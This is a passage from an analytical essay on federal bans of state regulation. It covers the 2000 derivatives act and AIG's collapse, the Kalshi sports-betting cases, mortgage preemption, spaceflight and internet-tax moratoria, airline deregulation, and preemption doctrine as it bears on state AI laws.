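Insurance law was a poor fit for naked swaps, because their buyers had nothing to insure, and Congress had overridden the gambling laws that might have treated them as bets. Dinallo also called the act one of the two most important causes of the crisis, along with the 1999 law that let banks, insurers and securities firms combine. He thought the act let firms use derivatives to make promises that other laws would have required them to back with capital. He had reason to blame federal law, since he was running for state attorney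 general at the time and defending the record of state insurance regulation. That makes his concession that federal law had left insurance regulation alone more credible.

His estimate that 80 percent of credit default swaps were speculative is weaker evidence. He reached it by comparing the notional amount of the swaps with the amount of debt in existence, but dealers' offsetting contracts inflate the notional amount. The comparison shows that many swaps could not have been insuring debt their buyers held, but it does not show how many were speculative.

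### Whether the ban caused the losses

Six of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's ten members, all Democratic appointees, endorsed its January 2011 report. They called the 2000 act "a key turning point in the march toward the financial crisis". They argued that credit default swaps had encouraged the sale of risky mortgage securities by letting investors buy protection on them. Swaps had also, they argued, made it possible to create securities that were purely bets on other mortgage securities, which multiplied the losses when those failed. They added that once the crisis came, the contracts between large firms spread panic because outsiders could not see who owed what to whom.

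The other four members, all Republican appointees, dissented. Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas rejected both too little and too much regulation as the cause of the crisis. They pointed out that banks had failed in several European countries with different and often stricter rules, and that some of those countries also had housing bubbles. Peter Wallison, in a separate dissent, blamed federal housing policy for creating millions of weak mortgages. He also noted that after Lehman failed, the market settled the credit default swaps on Lehman's own debt within weeks, for about $5.2 billion in net payments.

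The dissenters are more persuasive on the mortgages themselves. Homeowners would have defaulted whether or not anyone had written swaps on their loans, and firms lost heavily on securities they simply owned. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission itself describes how Merrill Lynch was surprised by its large holdings of supposedly super-safe mortgage securities, which cost the firm billions. AIG stopped selling most new protection on subprime mortgage securities in early 2006, yet banks kept creating them for more than a year. That weakens Dinallo's view that the mortgage boom could not have happened without cheap swaps, although other firms also sold protection.

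AIG's collapse had a second cause that had little to do with the ban. Its insurance companies lent out bonds they owned and received cash as collateral, usually slightly more than the bonds were worth. AIG invested the cash in longer-term assets, including about 65 percent in mortgage securities. Borrowers could return the bonds at short notice and demand their cash. When they did in September 2008, too much of the cash was in securities that nobody wanted to buy. The lending programme shrank from $58 billion to $34 billion between September 12 and September 30, according to John Kenny, a former counsel at the New York department, in the interview that Noonan summarised.

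AIG disclosed that by the end of 2008 about $43.7 billion of its federal support had gone to firms that had borrowed its bonds. About $49.5 billion had gone to buyers of its credit default swaps, partly as collateral and partly when a vehicle financed by the Federal Reserve bought the securities that the swaps protected. A reserve requirement on swaps would not have fixed the bond-lending problem, but each problem made the other worse. Kenny thought that borrowers left partly because of the trouble at Financial Products, and he doubted that the securities bought with their cash had lost much in actual payments, as opposed to market price. Without the swaps, the bond-lending programme might have survived.

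The ban also changed less than its critics often suggest. The CFTC's 1993 exemption already spared most swaps between large parties from futures-law requirements on capital and exchange trading, and it would have continued if Congress had done nothing in 2000. The act made a bigger practical difference for swaps on individual securities, whose legal status had been doubtful. Removing that doubt probably helped credit default swaps grow, but a narrower law could have done the same, so the ban on regulation does not explain all of that growth.

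This evidence does not support the claim that the ban caused the losses. At most, the ban helped one part of the market grow in a form that made the losses larger and harder to contain.

### Whether regulators would have limited them

A more modest claim is that the ban took power from regulators who might have limited the losses. Congress did take that power away, and a capital rule like those the CFTC asked about in 1998 could have constrained a seller like AIG. The three dissenters who wrote together also accepted that ineffective regulation and supervision partly explained AIG's failure.

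It is much less clear that anyone would have used the power. Born's successor at the CFTC had joined the recommendation to exclude swaps, and other regulators did little with the authority they had over the firms. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal agency for savings banks, supervised AIG's parent company because AIG owned a savings bank, and it could examine the whole group, including Financial Products. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that regulators in general "had ample power in many arenas and they chose not to use it". It cited, among other examples, the Federal Reserve's failure to set prudent standards for mortgage lending, and complained that firms could shop for the weakest supervisor. The commission's majority attributed these failures and the ban to the same faith in self-correcting markets. If that is right, officials who shared that faith would probably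 not have written strict swap rules even without the ban.

State insurance regulators help test how much the ban explains, because they kept their powers and used some of them. In September 2007 a task force of these regulators told AIG to wind down its bond lending, but a year later the programme was only about a quarter below its peak. New York had jurisdiction over 8.5 percent of the assets, because AIG had pooled the business of companies based in several states. The state also needed strong grounds to examine an insurer's parent company, and it relied on the thrift regulator for information about the rest of the group. The state regulators knew about the problem and had the power to act, but they still moved too slowly.

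The bond insurers offer the closest comparison with AIG. They held capital under state supervision, but they still guaranteed bad mortgage securities, and some came close to failure. Because ordinary insurance does not require the insurer to post collateral when prices fall, they had time to negotiate. The New York department arranged for customers of FGIC, a weak bond insurer, to accept about 17 cents on the dollar, while AIG's swap customers received full value with federal money. Dinallo thought the comparison unfair to Geithner, who was dealing with a far larger firm at the height of the panic. Still, the comparison suggests that insurance rules would probably not have stopped AIG from making a bad bet, but could have made the bet smaller and its failure slower.

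### What officials could not see

The best-supported claim is that the ban kept officials from seeing the risk build up. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission lists over-the-counter derivatives among the parts of the financial system that were "hidden from view". Officials believed the new instruments had spread risk around the system, but it was concentrated in a few firms. A month before Lehman's bankruptcy, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York was still asking for information about the firm's more than 900,000 derivatives contracts.

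The connection to the 2000 act is direct here. The act ended the CFTC's inquiry into reporting for excluded swaps and kept the SEC from demanding routine reports. No agency then built a record of who had sold what to whom, although the near-collapse of Long-Term Capital Management had already shown why such a record might be useful.

Private firms did not make up for the missing information, although the President's Working Group had relied on them in 1999 to check one another's credit. Dinallo told the commission's staff that AIG's customers wrongly assumed Financial Products could draw on the whole group's wealth to back its swaps. Most of that wealth was in insurance companies, and the parent could not take money out of them without state regulators' consent. He thought hedge funds had judged their trading partners better, which suggests that firms with enough at stake and enough skill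 could do so.

Reporting alone would not have been enough. The thrift regulator had access to AIG and missed the danger, and the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that AIG's own senior managers did not know the terms and risks of its mortgage swaps. Regulators might never have read a report listing $79 billion of protection. But a supervisor reading only AIG's books would not have known that many of the banks calling for collateral depended on the same few sellers, and a market-wide record could have shown that. The ban made it much less likely that anyone would notice the danger in time, whether or not the regulators of the day would have written good rules.

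### Federal rules in 2010, with the states kept out

Congress ended the ban in July 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act. The act repealed the main exclusions for swaps and gave the SEC authority over swaps on individual securities and the CFTC authority over most others. Standardised swaps now have to go through clearing houses, and many must trade on regulated platforms. Dealers have to register, hold capital, collect collateral and report their trades to central databases. The CFTC had asked about most of these measures in 1998.

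The act that replaced the ban of 2000 did not give power back to the states, and on insurance it displaced more state authority than the ban, which had left state insurance law alone. Section 722 provides that a swap "shall not be considered to be insurance" and that no state may regulate it as an insurance contract. A separate provision bars states from regulating swaps on securities as insurance. These clauses would have made New York's 2008 plan unlawful.

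That choice is defensible because large institutions trade the same swaps across the whole country, and fifty sets of capital rules would have been hard to reconcile with national clearing. In exchange, the states got federal agencies with both the duty and the power to supervise the market. But if those agencies relax the rules, a state insurance regulator can no longer step in as New York threatened to do.

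### The same clause and sports betting

Dodd-Frank also extended the CFTC's exclusive jurisdiction to swaps, which it defined broadly to include contracts whose payments depend on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". Fifteen years later, companies were relying on those words to offer sports betting without state gambling licences.

Kalshi, a New York company, runs an exchange that the CFTC approved in 2020. Its customers buy contracts on whether something will happen, such as an election result, and those holding the winning side are paid. In January 2025 it added contracts on sports. An exchange can list a new contract without waiting for approval by certifying to the CFTC that the contract is lawful. Sports accounted for over 90 percent of Kalshi's trades that year, and the company advertised itself as "the first app for legal sports betting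 in all 50 states". States told Kalshi to stop, since they license sports betting, commonly set a minimum age for it, and in many cases tax it. Kalshi replied that its contracts were swaps, so only the CFTC could regulate them.

Kalshi won its first ruling from a federal appeals court on April 6, 2026, in *KalshiEX LLC v. Flaherty*. The Third Circuit held, by two votes to one, that Kalshi's sports contracts fit the definition because teams, sponsors and broadcasters all gain or lose money on the outcome of games. The majority described the field that Congress had occupied as trading on federally licensed exchanges, not gambling, and concluded that New Jersey could not interfere with that trading. The 2000 act had moved the law in this direction before Dodd-Frank by extending the Commodity Exchange Act to certain events. But the court was deciding only whether to protect Kalshi while the case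 continued, so the company had to show no more than a reasonable chance of winning.

Judge Roth, in dissent, objected that such a broad reading would cover casino games and charity raffles. Because federal law bars ordinary people from trading swaps off an exchange, almost anyone who gambled elsewhere would then be committing a felony. She thought Congress could not have meant that, and would have said so far more plainly if it had wanted the CFTC to act as a national gambling commission.

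Other appeals courts then sided with the states, for different reasons. In August the Ninth Circuit's *KalshiEX, LLC v. Assad* (2026) agreed that federal law displaces state regulation of swaps traded on licensed exchanges, but held that Kalshi's sports contracts were bets, not swaps. It also relied on a CFTC regulation that prohibited contracts involving gaming. In September the Sixth Circuit's *KalshiEX LLC v. Schuler* (2026) went further in a case from Ohio and Tennessee. It found that Kalshi had not shown that its contracts were swaps, and that state gambling laws would still apply even if they were.

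In the latest appellate ruling, on November 17, the Fourth Circuit refused by two votes to one to stop Maryland from enforcing its gambling laws against Kalshi (Raymond, 2026, *Kalshi loses bid to prevent Maryland from policing prediction market*, Reuters). The two judges in the majority gave different reasons. One of them, Roger Gregory, wrote that Congress knows how to displace the states' traditional powers when it wants to.

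New Jersey had asked the Supreme Court to take its case in early September (Michigan Public, *New Jersey asks Supreme Court to resolve fight over Kalshi's future*, 2026). Ohio, 38 other states and the District of Columbia backed the request (Tupikova, *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court*, 2026). Christopher Dodd, the senator whose name the 2010 law bears, and Gary Gensler, who chaired the CFTC when it put the law into effect, also filed a brief on the states' side. They told the justices that Congress had not made the agency a betting regulator (Tupikova, *Dodd, Gensler and the AGA Tell the Supreme Court Dodd-Frank Did Not*, 2026). Their recollection is useful evidence of what the drafters intended, though courts give more weight to a statute's words than to its drafters' later accounts.

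The CFTC has taken Kalshi's side. In October it sued Utah to stop the state from applying its gambling laws, and the next day Utah brought felony charges against Kalshi and its two founders (Vladeck 2026, *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*). On December 4 the agency approved a rule amending the gaming regulation the Ninth Circuit had relied on (Newsroom America 2026, *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities*).

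Three days later Kalshi asked the Supreme Court not to hear New Jersey's case yet. It wants the justices to set aside the Sixth and Ninth Circuit rulings so that those courts can reconsider in light of the new rules (Gouker 2026, *Kalshi Doesn’t Want SCOTUS To Take Case Yet, But Nevada Does*). The CFTC has also proposed a rule that would refine a key term in the statute, as Congress authorized it to do. If the courts accept this approach, the CFTC will be able to change how much state gambling law survives by changing its own regulations, without a new vote in Congress.

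## What happened under four other federal bans on regulation

Congress freed the whole derivatives market at once in 2000, so nobody can compare dealers who gained that freedom with similar dealers who did not. A 2004 federal banking rule allows such a comparison because it exempted some mortgage lenders from state law while their competitors in the same states remained bound by it.

### Mortgage lending

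The states moved first against predatory lending, or loans whose terms trap or deceive the borrower. One common trap was a refinancing loan with a high interest rate and a prepayment penalty, a fee for paying the loan off early, which made it costly to switch to a better loan. Congress had restricted such terms in 1994, but only for loans above certain price thresholds, and in the boom years almost no lender made loans expensive enough to reach them. North Carolina passed a stricter law in 1999. In *The Preemption Effect*, Ding, Quercia and colleagues (2010) count 20 states and the District of Columbia with strong laws by the end of 2006.

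In January 2004 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Treasury bureau that supervises national banks, exempted those banks and their operating subsidiaries from most state laws on loan terms. The Comptroller, John D. Hawke Jr., had defended the derivatives freeze as a Treasury official in 1998. In announcing the rule, the OCC (2004) argued that conflicting state laws raise costs, which banks must absorb, pass on to customers or avoid by lending less. State law on contracts, accidents, taxes and zoning still applied.

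The rule had no end date, and it set standards of its own. The OCC's *Bank Activities and Operations; Real Estate Lending and Appraisals* (2004) barred banks from making consumer loans based mainly on what they could recover by foreclosing, without regard to the borrower's ability to repay. It also barred unfair and deceptive practices. Consumer groups had asked the OCC to prohibit particular practices by name, but neither standard mentioned prepayment penalties.

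Two teams of economists later measured the exemption's effect. *Deregulation, Competition and the Race to the Bottom* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, 2015) compared loans from OCC-supervised lenders with loans from other lenders, before and after the exemption, in states with predatory-lending laws. It compared loans made in the same county in the same month, so that a local housing boom would affect both groups alike. As a further check, it included states without such laws, where the exemption should have changed little.

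Their most cautious estimate is that OCC lenders became about 14 percent more likely than others to write a loan with a prepayment penalty. They compare that with an overall rate of about 30 percent, so the figure probably means percentage points. Besides costing borrowers money, the penalty makes other risky loan features profitable. A lender can afford to offer a low "teaser" rate for two years only if the borrower cannot cheaply pay off the loan when the rate jumps. National banks also began lending to people with credit scores averaging 40 points lower than those of their earlier borrowers.

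In counties where national banks already had a large share of the market, competitors still bound by state law responded by making more loans with risky features that the law did not restrict, such as interest-only payments. Those lenders' mortgages were 3.5 percent more likely to default. The published version, *Partial deregulation and competition* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar 2019), also reports this competition effect. For the national banks themselves, its abstract mentions only prepayment penalties, while the draft also listed loans whose balance grows over time.

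Ding and colleagues followed about 1.1 million mortgages issued between 2002 and 2006, all sold to investors and nearly all made to riskier borrowers. They recorded which ones defaulted, meaning they fell at least 90 days behind, between December 2006 and December 2008. Their calculation for fixed-rate refinancing loans follows.

- Before the exemption, national banks' loans in states with strong laws had 0.65 times the odds of default of their loans in other states, after adjustment for credit scores, house prices and unemployment.
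- After it, the ratio was about 0.86, so the advantage of the strong-law states had shrunk. The ratio had risen by roughly 32 percent.
- Some of that rise might reflect a general decline in lending in those states. Independent mortgage companies, which state law still bound, showed a rise of about 10 percent on the same measure.
- Dividing the first change by the second leaves an increase of 20 percent in the odds of default, which Ding and colleagues attribute to the exemption.

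The draft found almost no effect on adjustable-rate refinancing and none on home-purchase loans. The home-purchase result fits the draft's explanation, since most state laws barely addressed those loans, but the refinancing result fits less well. The abstract of the journal version, *The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2012), instead calls the results most robust for adjustable-rate refinancing. Both versions conclude that the exemption raised defaults, but they disagree about which loans were affected, which is a good reason not to rely on the 20 percent figure.

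The method has other weak points. It assumes that, without the exemption, the banks' lending would have changed as the independent companies' lending did. If those companies were taking more risk to keep up with the banks, as Di Maggio and colleagues found for other lenders generally, the method understates the effect. The sample also leaves out loans that failed or that borrowers paid off before December 2006. JPMorgan Chase and HSBC changed regulators when they moved to national charters in 2004, so part of the change among national banks may come from their joining the group.

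The main objection is that national banks made only a small share of subprime loans. Dugan (2010), in *Statement of John C. Dugan*, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that their share was 10.6 percent between 2005 and 2007, the worst years. Dugan, Hawke's successor as Comptroller, added that lenders subject to state authority made 72 percent of all non-prime loans. National banks' non-prime loans had a foreclosure rate of 22 percent, compared with a market average of 25.7 percent. He argued that if banking groups had wanted to escape state law, they would have moved their subprime business into their national banks, but several large groups did the opposite.

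Phil Angelides, who chaired the commission, was unpersuaded. Medill (2010), a journalism school's news service, quoted him as saying, "You tied the hands of the states and then you sat on your hands." McCoy (2009) had told a House hearing that banks, savings institutions and their affiliates made about 54 percent of higher-priced loans in 2006. That figure need not contradict Dugan's, because it includes affiliates that state law still covered.

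Dugan's numbers are good evidence against blaming the exemption for the mortgage crisis, but they don't contradict the economists' finding that the exempted lenders' own loans got worse. They also raise the question of why the states didn't prevent more bad loans, since so many came from companies they could regulate. Some states had no strong law, and the strong laws varied in what they covered. American Banker's *Dugan Is Wrong About Blame for Crisis* points out that federal regulators also put no meaningful binding limits on non-prime loan terms until July 2008. Dugan ended his testimony by asking for minimum federal standards for every mortgage lender, and thought the crisis would have been much less severe if they had existed ten years earlier.

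Supporters of the exemption pointed to its effects on banks. Mason, Kulick and Singer (2010), in *The Economic Impact of Eliminating Preemption of State Consumer Protection Laws*, a paper that the American Bankers Association supported, cite an OCC economist's work on how bank share prices moved when the agency announced its plans. He concluded that state lending laws weighed most on smaller companies operating in several states, and that the exemption did not hurt state banks. But share prices reflect what investors expected banks to earn, and are weak evidence of whether borrowers were better off. The 40-point fall in credit scores can also be read as a sign of wider access to credit, at least for people who kept their homes.

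Congress narrowed the exemption in 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act. Federal law now overrides a state consumer law that discriminates against national banks or would prevent or significantly interfere with their business, and the banks' subsidiaries are no longer exempt. The OCC still uses the remaining exemption. In May 2026, its *Preemption Determination on State Interest-on-Escrow Laws* (2026) concluded that federal law overrides state laws requiring banks to pay interest on money that homeowners set aside for taxes and insurance.

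### Commercial spaceflight

The 2004 spaceflight act restricts the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), not the states. The FAA licenses private launches, protects people on the ground, and sets rules for the crew's qualifications and training. But it may not write design rules to protect the people aboard until an accident or a close call has exposed a danger. Instead, companies must tell passengers about the risks in writing, and passengers must waive certain legal claims.

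Congress called this a learning period. Engineers were meant to try different designs, learn from flights and write voluntary standards, and the FAA could later base its rules on those standards.

| When Congress acted | New end date |
|---|---|
| December 2004 | December 23, 2012 |
| February 2012, in a law on aviation | October 1, 2015 |
| November 2015, in a law on commercial space | October 1, 2023 |
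| September 2023, in a bill to keep the government open | January 1, 2024 |
| Winter of 2023–24, by stages | May 11, 2024 |
| Spring 2024 | January 1, 2025 |
| May 2024, in another law on aviation | January 1, 2028 |

The last date is still in effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2026). If Congress does not change it, the ban will have lasted 23 years instead of the intended eight.

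As of May 2025, no commercial mission had killed a passenger, a government astronaut or a bystander, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety*. But a test flight of Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo killed a crew member in 2014. Federal accident investigators found that the co-pilot had unlocked a movable part of the tail too early, and that the builder had not guarded against that single mistake. A design rule might have required such a safeguard, but in 2015 Congress extended the ban for eight years.

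Private companies have flown people to space only dozens of times, which is too few to show that their vehicles are safe. The Space Shuttle lost two crews in 135 missions. A vehicle with the same rate of fatal accidents would have about a 47 percent chance of completing 50 flights without losing anyone.

It is harder to establish what the learning period has taught, because for a long time nobody had said how to judge this. In October 2017, nearly thirteen years into the ban, the FAA gave Congress a list of proposed indicators of whether the industry and the agency were ready for safety rules. The agency then hired the RAND Corporation, a research institute, for an outside review that the 2015 law required. RAND advised in 2023 that Congress let the ban expire that October. The FAA convened an expert committee in April 2023 to advise on the first rules, and in September it reported that it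 and the industry were "ready to develop and transition to a new safety framework". But the Congressional Research Service (2024) also noted the lack of measurable ways to assess the industry's readiness.

Advocates of the ban read the same history differently. The Alliance for Space Development's *Learning Period and Informed Consent* compares it with the early years of aviation, when designers improved aircraft quickly without rules, and argues that regulation should target practices that flight has proved unsafe, not dangers that officials imagine. Some advocates also want voluntary industry standards in place before any federal rules. That makes some sense for an industry with so few flights, but a company that dislikes regulation has little reason to hurry the standards along if their absence keeps the ban in place, and Congress set no penalty for delay. When Congress reconsidered the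 ban in 2023 and 2024, Aerospace America reported that a House bill would have extended it and a Senate bill would have had officials and companies start drafting rules together. Congress extended the ban.

### Internet access taxes

The Internet Tax Freedom Act mainly targeted state and local taxes on the monthly charge for an internet connection. It did not exempt online shopping from ordinary sales tax, though people often think it did. Most online sellers could avoid collecting that tax because of a 1992 Supreme Court decision, which the Court overturned in 2018.

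Goodman (2025), in *House Moratorium on State AI Laws is Over-Broad, Unproductive, and Likely Unconstitutional*, calls the ban's original three years a plausible learning period and considers taxes a far better defined target than AI. The advisory commission Congress had created reported in 2000 but could not reach the two-thirds majority it needed to make a formal recommendation. Congress let the ban lapse in October 2001 and revived it about five weeks later. It lapsed again in November 2003 for thirteen months, and Congress then restored it retroactively. The later renewals, up to the permanent ban of 2016, were usually small items in larger bills.

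Even this narrow subject changed over time. The 1998 definition of internet access suited dial-up connections. When telephone companies began selling faster connections over their own lines, some states taxed those connections as telecommunications. Congress then rewrote the definition in 2004 and again in 2007.

States that already taxed internet access in 1998 could continue, and a handful did so until Congress ended their exception in 2020. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that ending it would cost those states several hundred million dollars a year. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research group that opposed the ban, estimated that all the other states were together forgoing about $6.5 billion a year. That estimate is less certain because it assumes that every state with a sales tax would have applied it to internet bills.

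The exception made it possible to test whether the ban helped people get online. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, studied whether households in states that taxed internet access were less likely to buy broadband. It estimated that they were, but the effect was not statistically significant, while income and education mattered a great deal. A tax of a few percent on a bill of $30 or $40 probably deterred some households, but there is no evidence that such taxes held back the internet as a whole, or that the ban did any serious harm beyond the lost revenue.

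### Airlines

Congress had an unusually good comparison to draw on when it passed the Airline Deregulation Act in 1978, because the federal Civil Aeronautics Board controlled fares on flights between states but not within them. Local airlines in California and Texas, under looser state control, charged roughly half as much as interstate carriers for trips of similar length.

Fares fell once Congress had phased out the board's control. The economists Steven Morrison and Clifford Winston estimated in the 1990s that travellers were paying about a fifth less than they would have paid under continued regulation. The estimate depends on a guess about what the board would have done, and fares had been falling before 1978 as jets made flying cheaper. Passengers at airports dominated by a single airline gained less, but few economists doubt that most travellers benefited. The gains came mainly from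 ending federal price control, and there is much less evidence about what the ban on state rules added. The ban presumably stopped some states from protecting local carriers or forcing airlines to keep unprofitable routes.

The ban also blocked state rules and lawsuits that had little to do with setting fares. Congress barred state laws "relating to" rates, routes or services, and the Supreme Court read those words broadly. In 1992 it held that state attorneys general could not enforce their guidelines on misleading fare advertisements. Three years later, in a case about American Airlines' frequent-flyer programme, it let customers sue for breach of contract but not under Illinois's consumer fraud statute. In 2014 it unanimously rejected a claim by a Minnesota rabbi whom Northwest Airlines had expelled from its programme, allegedly for complaining too often. The ban barred his claim because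 it relied on a duty of good faith that state law imposed on the parties.

A federal appeals court applied the same wording to a New York law passed after passengers spent hours trapped in grounded planes in 2007. The law required airlines to supply water, food and working toilets after three hours, and the court struck it down in 2008 because it regulated service. The federal Transportation Department adopted its own rule on long delays at the end of 2009. One can read this as a success, because passengers got a single national rule, or as a failure, because for nearly two years nobody enforced a rule that almost everyone thought reasonable.

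Airlines argue that letting each state apply its own consumer law to them would bring back through the courts the regulation that Congress abolished. Consumer advocates reply that only the department can police unfair practices, that it has limited staff, and that passengers cannot sue under the statute it enforces. Both are right about the facts. The act was narrower than the ban on all state regulation of aircraft that Bullock imagined. But Congress wanted to end control of fares, and the act may also deny a passenger deceived about a fare a remedy that a deceived buyer of almost anything else would have.

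### Comparing the four

The two bans with the better results, covering airlines and internet taxes, dealt with prices and taxes. Any damage would have shown up quickly, in higher fares or state budget shortfalls, and lawmakers could have reversed it. Harm from bad mortgages takes longer to appear. Many borrowers who signed loans with low initial rates in 2004 and 2005 did not fall behind until 2007 or 2008, after the lender had sold the loan and other lenders had adopted the same terms. Spaceflight has a more extreme version of this problem, since a serious design fault may not show up for a hundred flights.

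Long experience with an industry seems to help, but it does not guarantee a good result. Congress knew the airlines well. Regulators also knew mortgages well, and several states had already tried out rules, but the OCC overrode those rules just as the market was changing fastest. In both cases, the outcome also depended on what replaced the state rules. Airlines had to compete for passengers who could see the price. The OCC replaced state mortgage laws with two vaguer lending standards. It enforced those standards while depending on fees from the banks it supervised, some of which had recently chosen it over a state regulator.

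Of the three temporary bans, only the 1998 derivatives freeze ended on time, and Congress replaced it with an open-ended exemption less than two years later. The internet tax ban expired twice, but only because Congress was late in renewing it. Congress has postponed the end of the spaceflight ban at every deadline so far. None of the three bans has been followed by the rules that the waiting period was supposed to prepare, although the spaceflight ban still could be in 2028. Renewing a ban can be reasonable, and by 2016 Congress had good reason to think that the internet tax ban did little harm. But each renewal needed only a line in a must-pass bill, which was easier than debating whether to end the ban and write rules.

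Four cases cannot prove much, because they differ in subject, length, target and what replaced the banned rules, so several explanations fit them equally well. They are also the cases that people remember. Economists studied the mortgage exemption closely because a crash followed it, and nobody has a list of the forgotten bans that caused no trouble or whose harm went unnoticed. The most useful measurements came from places where a rule bound some firms and not others, which allowed comparisons of national banks with independent lenders, Californian flights with interstate ones, and states that taxed internet access with states that did not. A ban that covers every state and every firm from the start prevents such comparisons.

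## How a federal ban displaces state law, and where the Constitution limits it

A ban on state regulation takes effect mainly in court. A state sues a company under a state law, the company answers that Congress has overridden that law, and a judge decides whether Congress did so and whether it had the power. Judges start from the Supremacy Clause, which tells them which law to follow when state and federal law conflict. The Supreme Court called it "a rule of decision" in *Murphy v. Nat'l Collegiate Athletic Ass'n* (2018). The clause does not give Congress any power to make law, so Congress must find that power elsewhere in the Constitution, usually in its authority over trade between the states.

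### Express, field and conflict preemption

Congress preempts state law expressly when it writes the override into a statute. The federal pesticide statute, for example, bars states from imposing labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. John Durnell used the weedkiller Roundup for about twenty years, developed a blood cancer, and won $1.25 million from a Missouri jury because its maker, Monsanto, had failed to warn him. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had approved Roundup's label without a cancer warning, and Monsanto had to use the label as approved. In *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (June 2026), seven Supreme Court justices held that the statute barred Durnell's claim. Missouri had no labelling law for Roundup, but the justices treated the duty to warn as a state requirement because it would have forced Monsanto to change the label.

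Justice Jackson dissented, joined by Justice Gorsuch. Federal law already forbids selling a pesticide without adequate warnings, and under the statute the EPA's approval is only initial evidence that a label complies. In her view, Missouri was enforcing that same duty and had added no new requirement. She also thought lawsuits were useful because they push companies to look for dangers in their own products. The majority replied that the EPA has its own ways to learn of dangers. Manufacturers must report new evidence of harm, the agency must review each pesticide every 15 years, and anyone can petition it to change a label. The majority could give that answer because Congress had assigned this work to an agency.

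Under field preemption, federal law can displace state law without an express clause if Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that judges infer it left no room for the states. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona law that made it a state crime for immigrants not to carry their federal registration papers. Arizona had largely copied the federal rule, but Congress had created a complete registration system, so even a matching state rule was invalid.

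Conflict preemption applies when nobody could obey both the federal and the state law, or when the state law would obstruct what Congress set out to do. In *Mutual Pharmaceutical Co. v. Bartlett* (2013), a woman badly injured by a generic painkiller had won a verdict under New Hampshire law. To avoid liability, the manufacturer would have had to change the drug's ingredients or strengthen its warning label. Federal law forbids makers of generic drugs to do either on their own, so the Supreme Court threw out the verdict.

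Field and conflict preemption do little to state AI laws at present. As Goodman pointed out in 2025, Congress had not substantively regulated AI, so there was no federal field to protect and no federal duty for most state laws to contradict. The main exceptions are products that a federal agency already approves. Under a 2008 ruling that the *Monsanto* majority relied on, a medical device that has passed the Food and Drug Administration's full premarket review is protected from state safety claims that would add to the federal requirements. This protection would cover devices that run on AI. To displace state AI law in general, Congress would need to pass an express preemption clause.

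### How judges read a preemption clause

For decades, judges began with a presumption against preemption. In 1947 the Supreme Court said that federal law should not displace the states' traditional powers unless that was Congress's "clear and manifest purpose". The usual examples of those powers are health, safety and consumer protection, and most state AI laws fall under one of them.

The presumption has since lost much of its force. In a 2016 case about Puerto Rico's debts, the Court said that when a statute contains an express preemption clause, judges should apply no presumption and rely on the plain wording. Lower courts disagree about how broadly this applies, especially in injury suits. The presumption still matters when a company has no express clause and asks a judge to infer preemption. A company with an express clause has an easier task, because it only has to show that the clause's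 ordinary meaning covers the state law.

Judges' politics are a poor guide to these cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Thomas Assigns Himself A Majority Opinion* (2026), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, describes Justice Thomas as a longtime sceptic of federal preemption. It says Justice Gorsuch holds much the same view, while Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Alito and Kavanaugh favour broader preemption. The post suggested in April that Monsanto might struggle to find five votes, but the company won seven, including those of Thomas, Sotomayor and Kagan, probably because the pesticide statute had an express preemption clause.

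Small differences in wording can decide how much state law survives. The Supreme Court has read "related to" in the airline act so broadly that the act displaces even general consumer statutes. The Congressional Research Service concludes that states could generally enforce such statutes against airlines only if Congress exempted those statutes from the act. But the Court has also said that some state laws affect fares too remotely for the act to displace them. State gambling and prostitution laws, for example, still apply on aeroplanes.

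Justice Scalia complained in 1997 that a "relate to" clause cannot be applied literally, since everything is related to everything else. In May 2026, Justice Kavanaugh similarly called "with respect to" and "related to" somewhat elastic phrases whose breadth depends on context. Congress can narrow such phrases by adding conditions. The federal trucking statute, for instance, preempts only state laws that concern "the transportation of property", and in 2013 the Court relied on those words to let a New Hampshire man sue a towing company that had disposed of his car.

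An AI statute that overrode state laws "related to" AI would reach much further than one that overrode only laws "targeting" AI development. As companies build AI into hiring, lending and medicine, a growing number of general laws will relate to it in some way.

Kavanaugh's remark came in the Supreme Court's *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC* (2026), which shows how judges treat a savings clause. A truck veered off course in Illinois and hit Shawn Montgomery's parked tractor-trailer, and he lost a leg. He sued the freight broker that had arranged the shipment, arguing that it should not have hired a carrier with a poor safety rating. Federal law overrides state laws related to brokers' prices, routes and services, but a savings clause preserves states' authority over safety "with respect to motor vehicles". Two federal appeals courts had held that this clause did not cover claims against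 brokers, who own no trucks. All nine justices disagreed, reasoning that "with respect to" means "concerning" and that a duty to choose a safe trucking company concerns trucks.

The broker objected that this made the statute inconsistent, since a neighbouring provision on brokerage within a single state had no safety exception. Justice Barrett conceded that the difference was puzzling but wrote, "Better to live with the mystery than to rewrite the statute." That approach helped an injured driver, but it could hurt a state that relied on a badly drafted exception. Judges who read the House's 2025 AI moratorium this way would have had to give effect to the "and" joining its three conditions, whatever state laws the drafters had meant to spare.

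### Whether Congress can ban state rules and put nothing in their place

The Constitution allows Congress to regulate people and companies but not to give orders to state governments, a limit called the anticommandeering rule. In 1992 the Supreme Court applied the rule to a federal law that made states either regulate radioactive waste as Congress directed or take ownership of it. In 1997 the Court struck down a requirement that local police carry out background checks on people buying handguns.

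*Murphy* extended the rule to federal laws that tell states what they may not do. A 1992 federal statute barred most states from authorising sports betting, without making it a federal crime. In 2014, New Jersey repealed its ban on sports betting at casinos and racetracks, and sports leagues sued. The leagues and the federal government argued that Congress could forbid a state to pass a law even though it could not order a state to pass one. The Supreme Court called that distinction "empty". It compared the statute to stationing federal officers in state legislatures with the power to stop members from voting.

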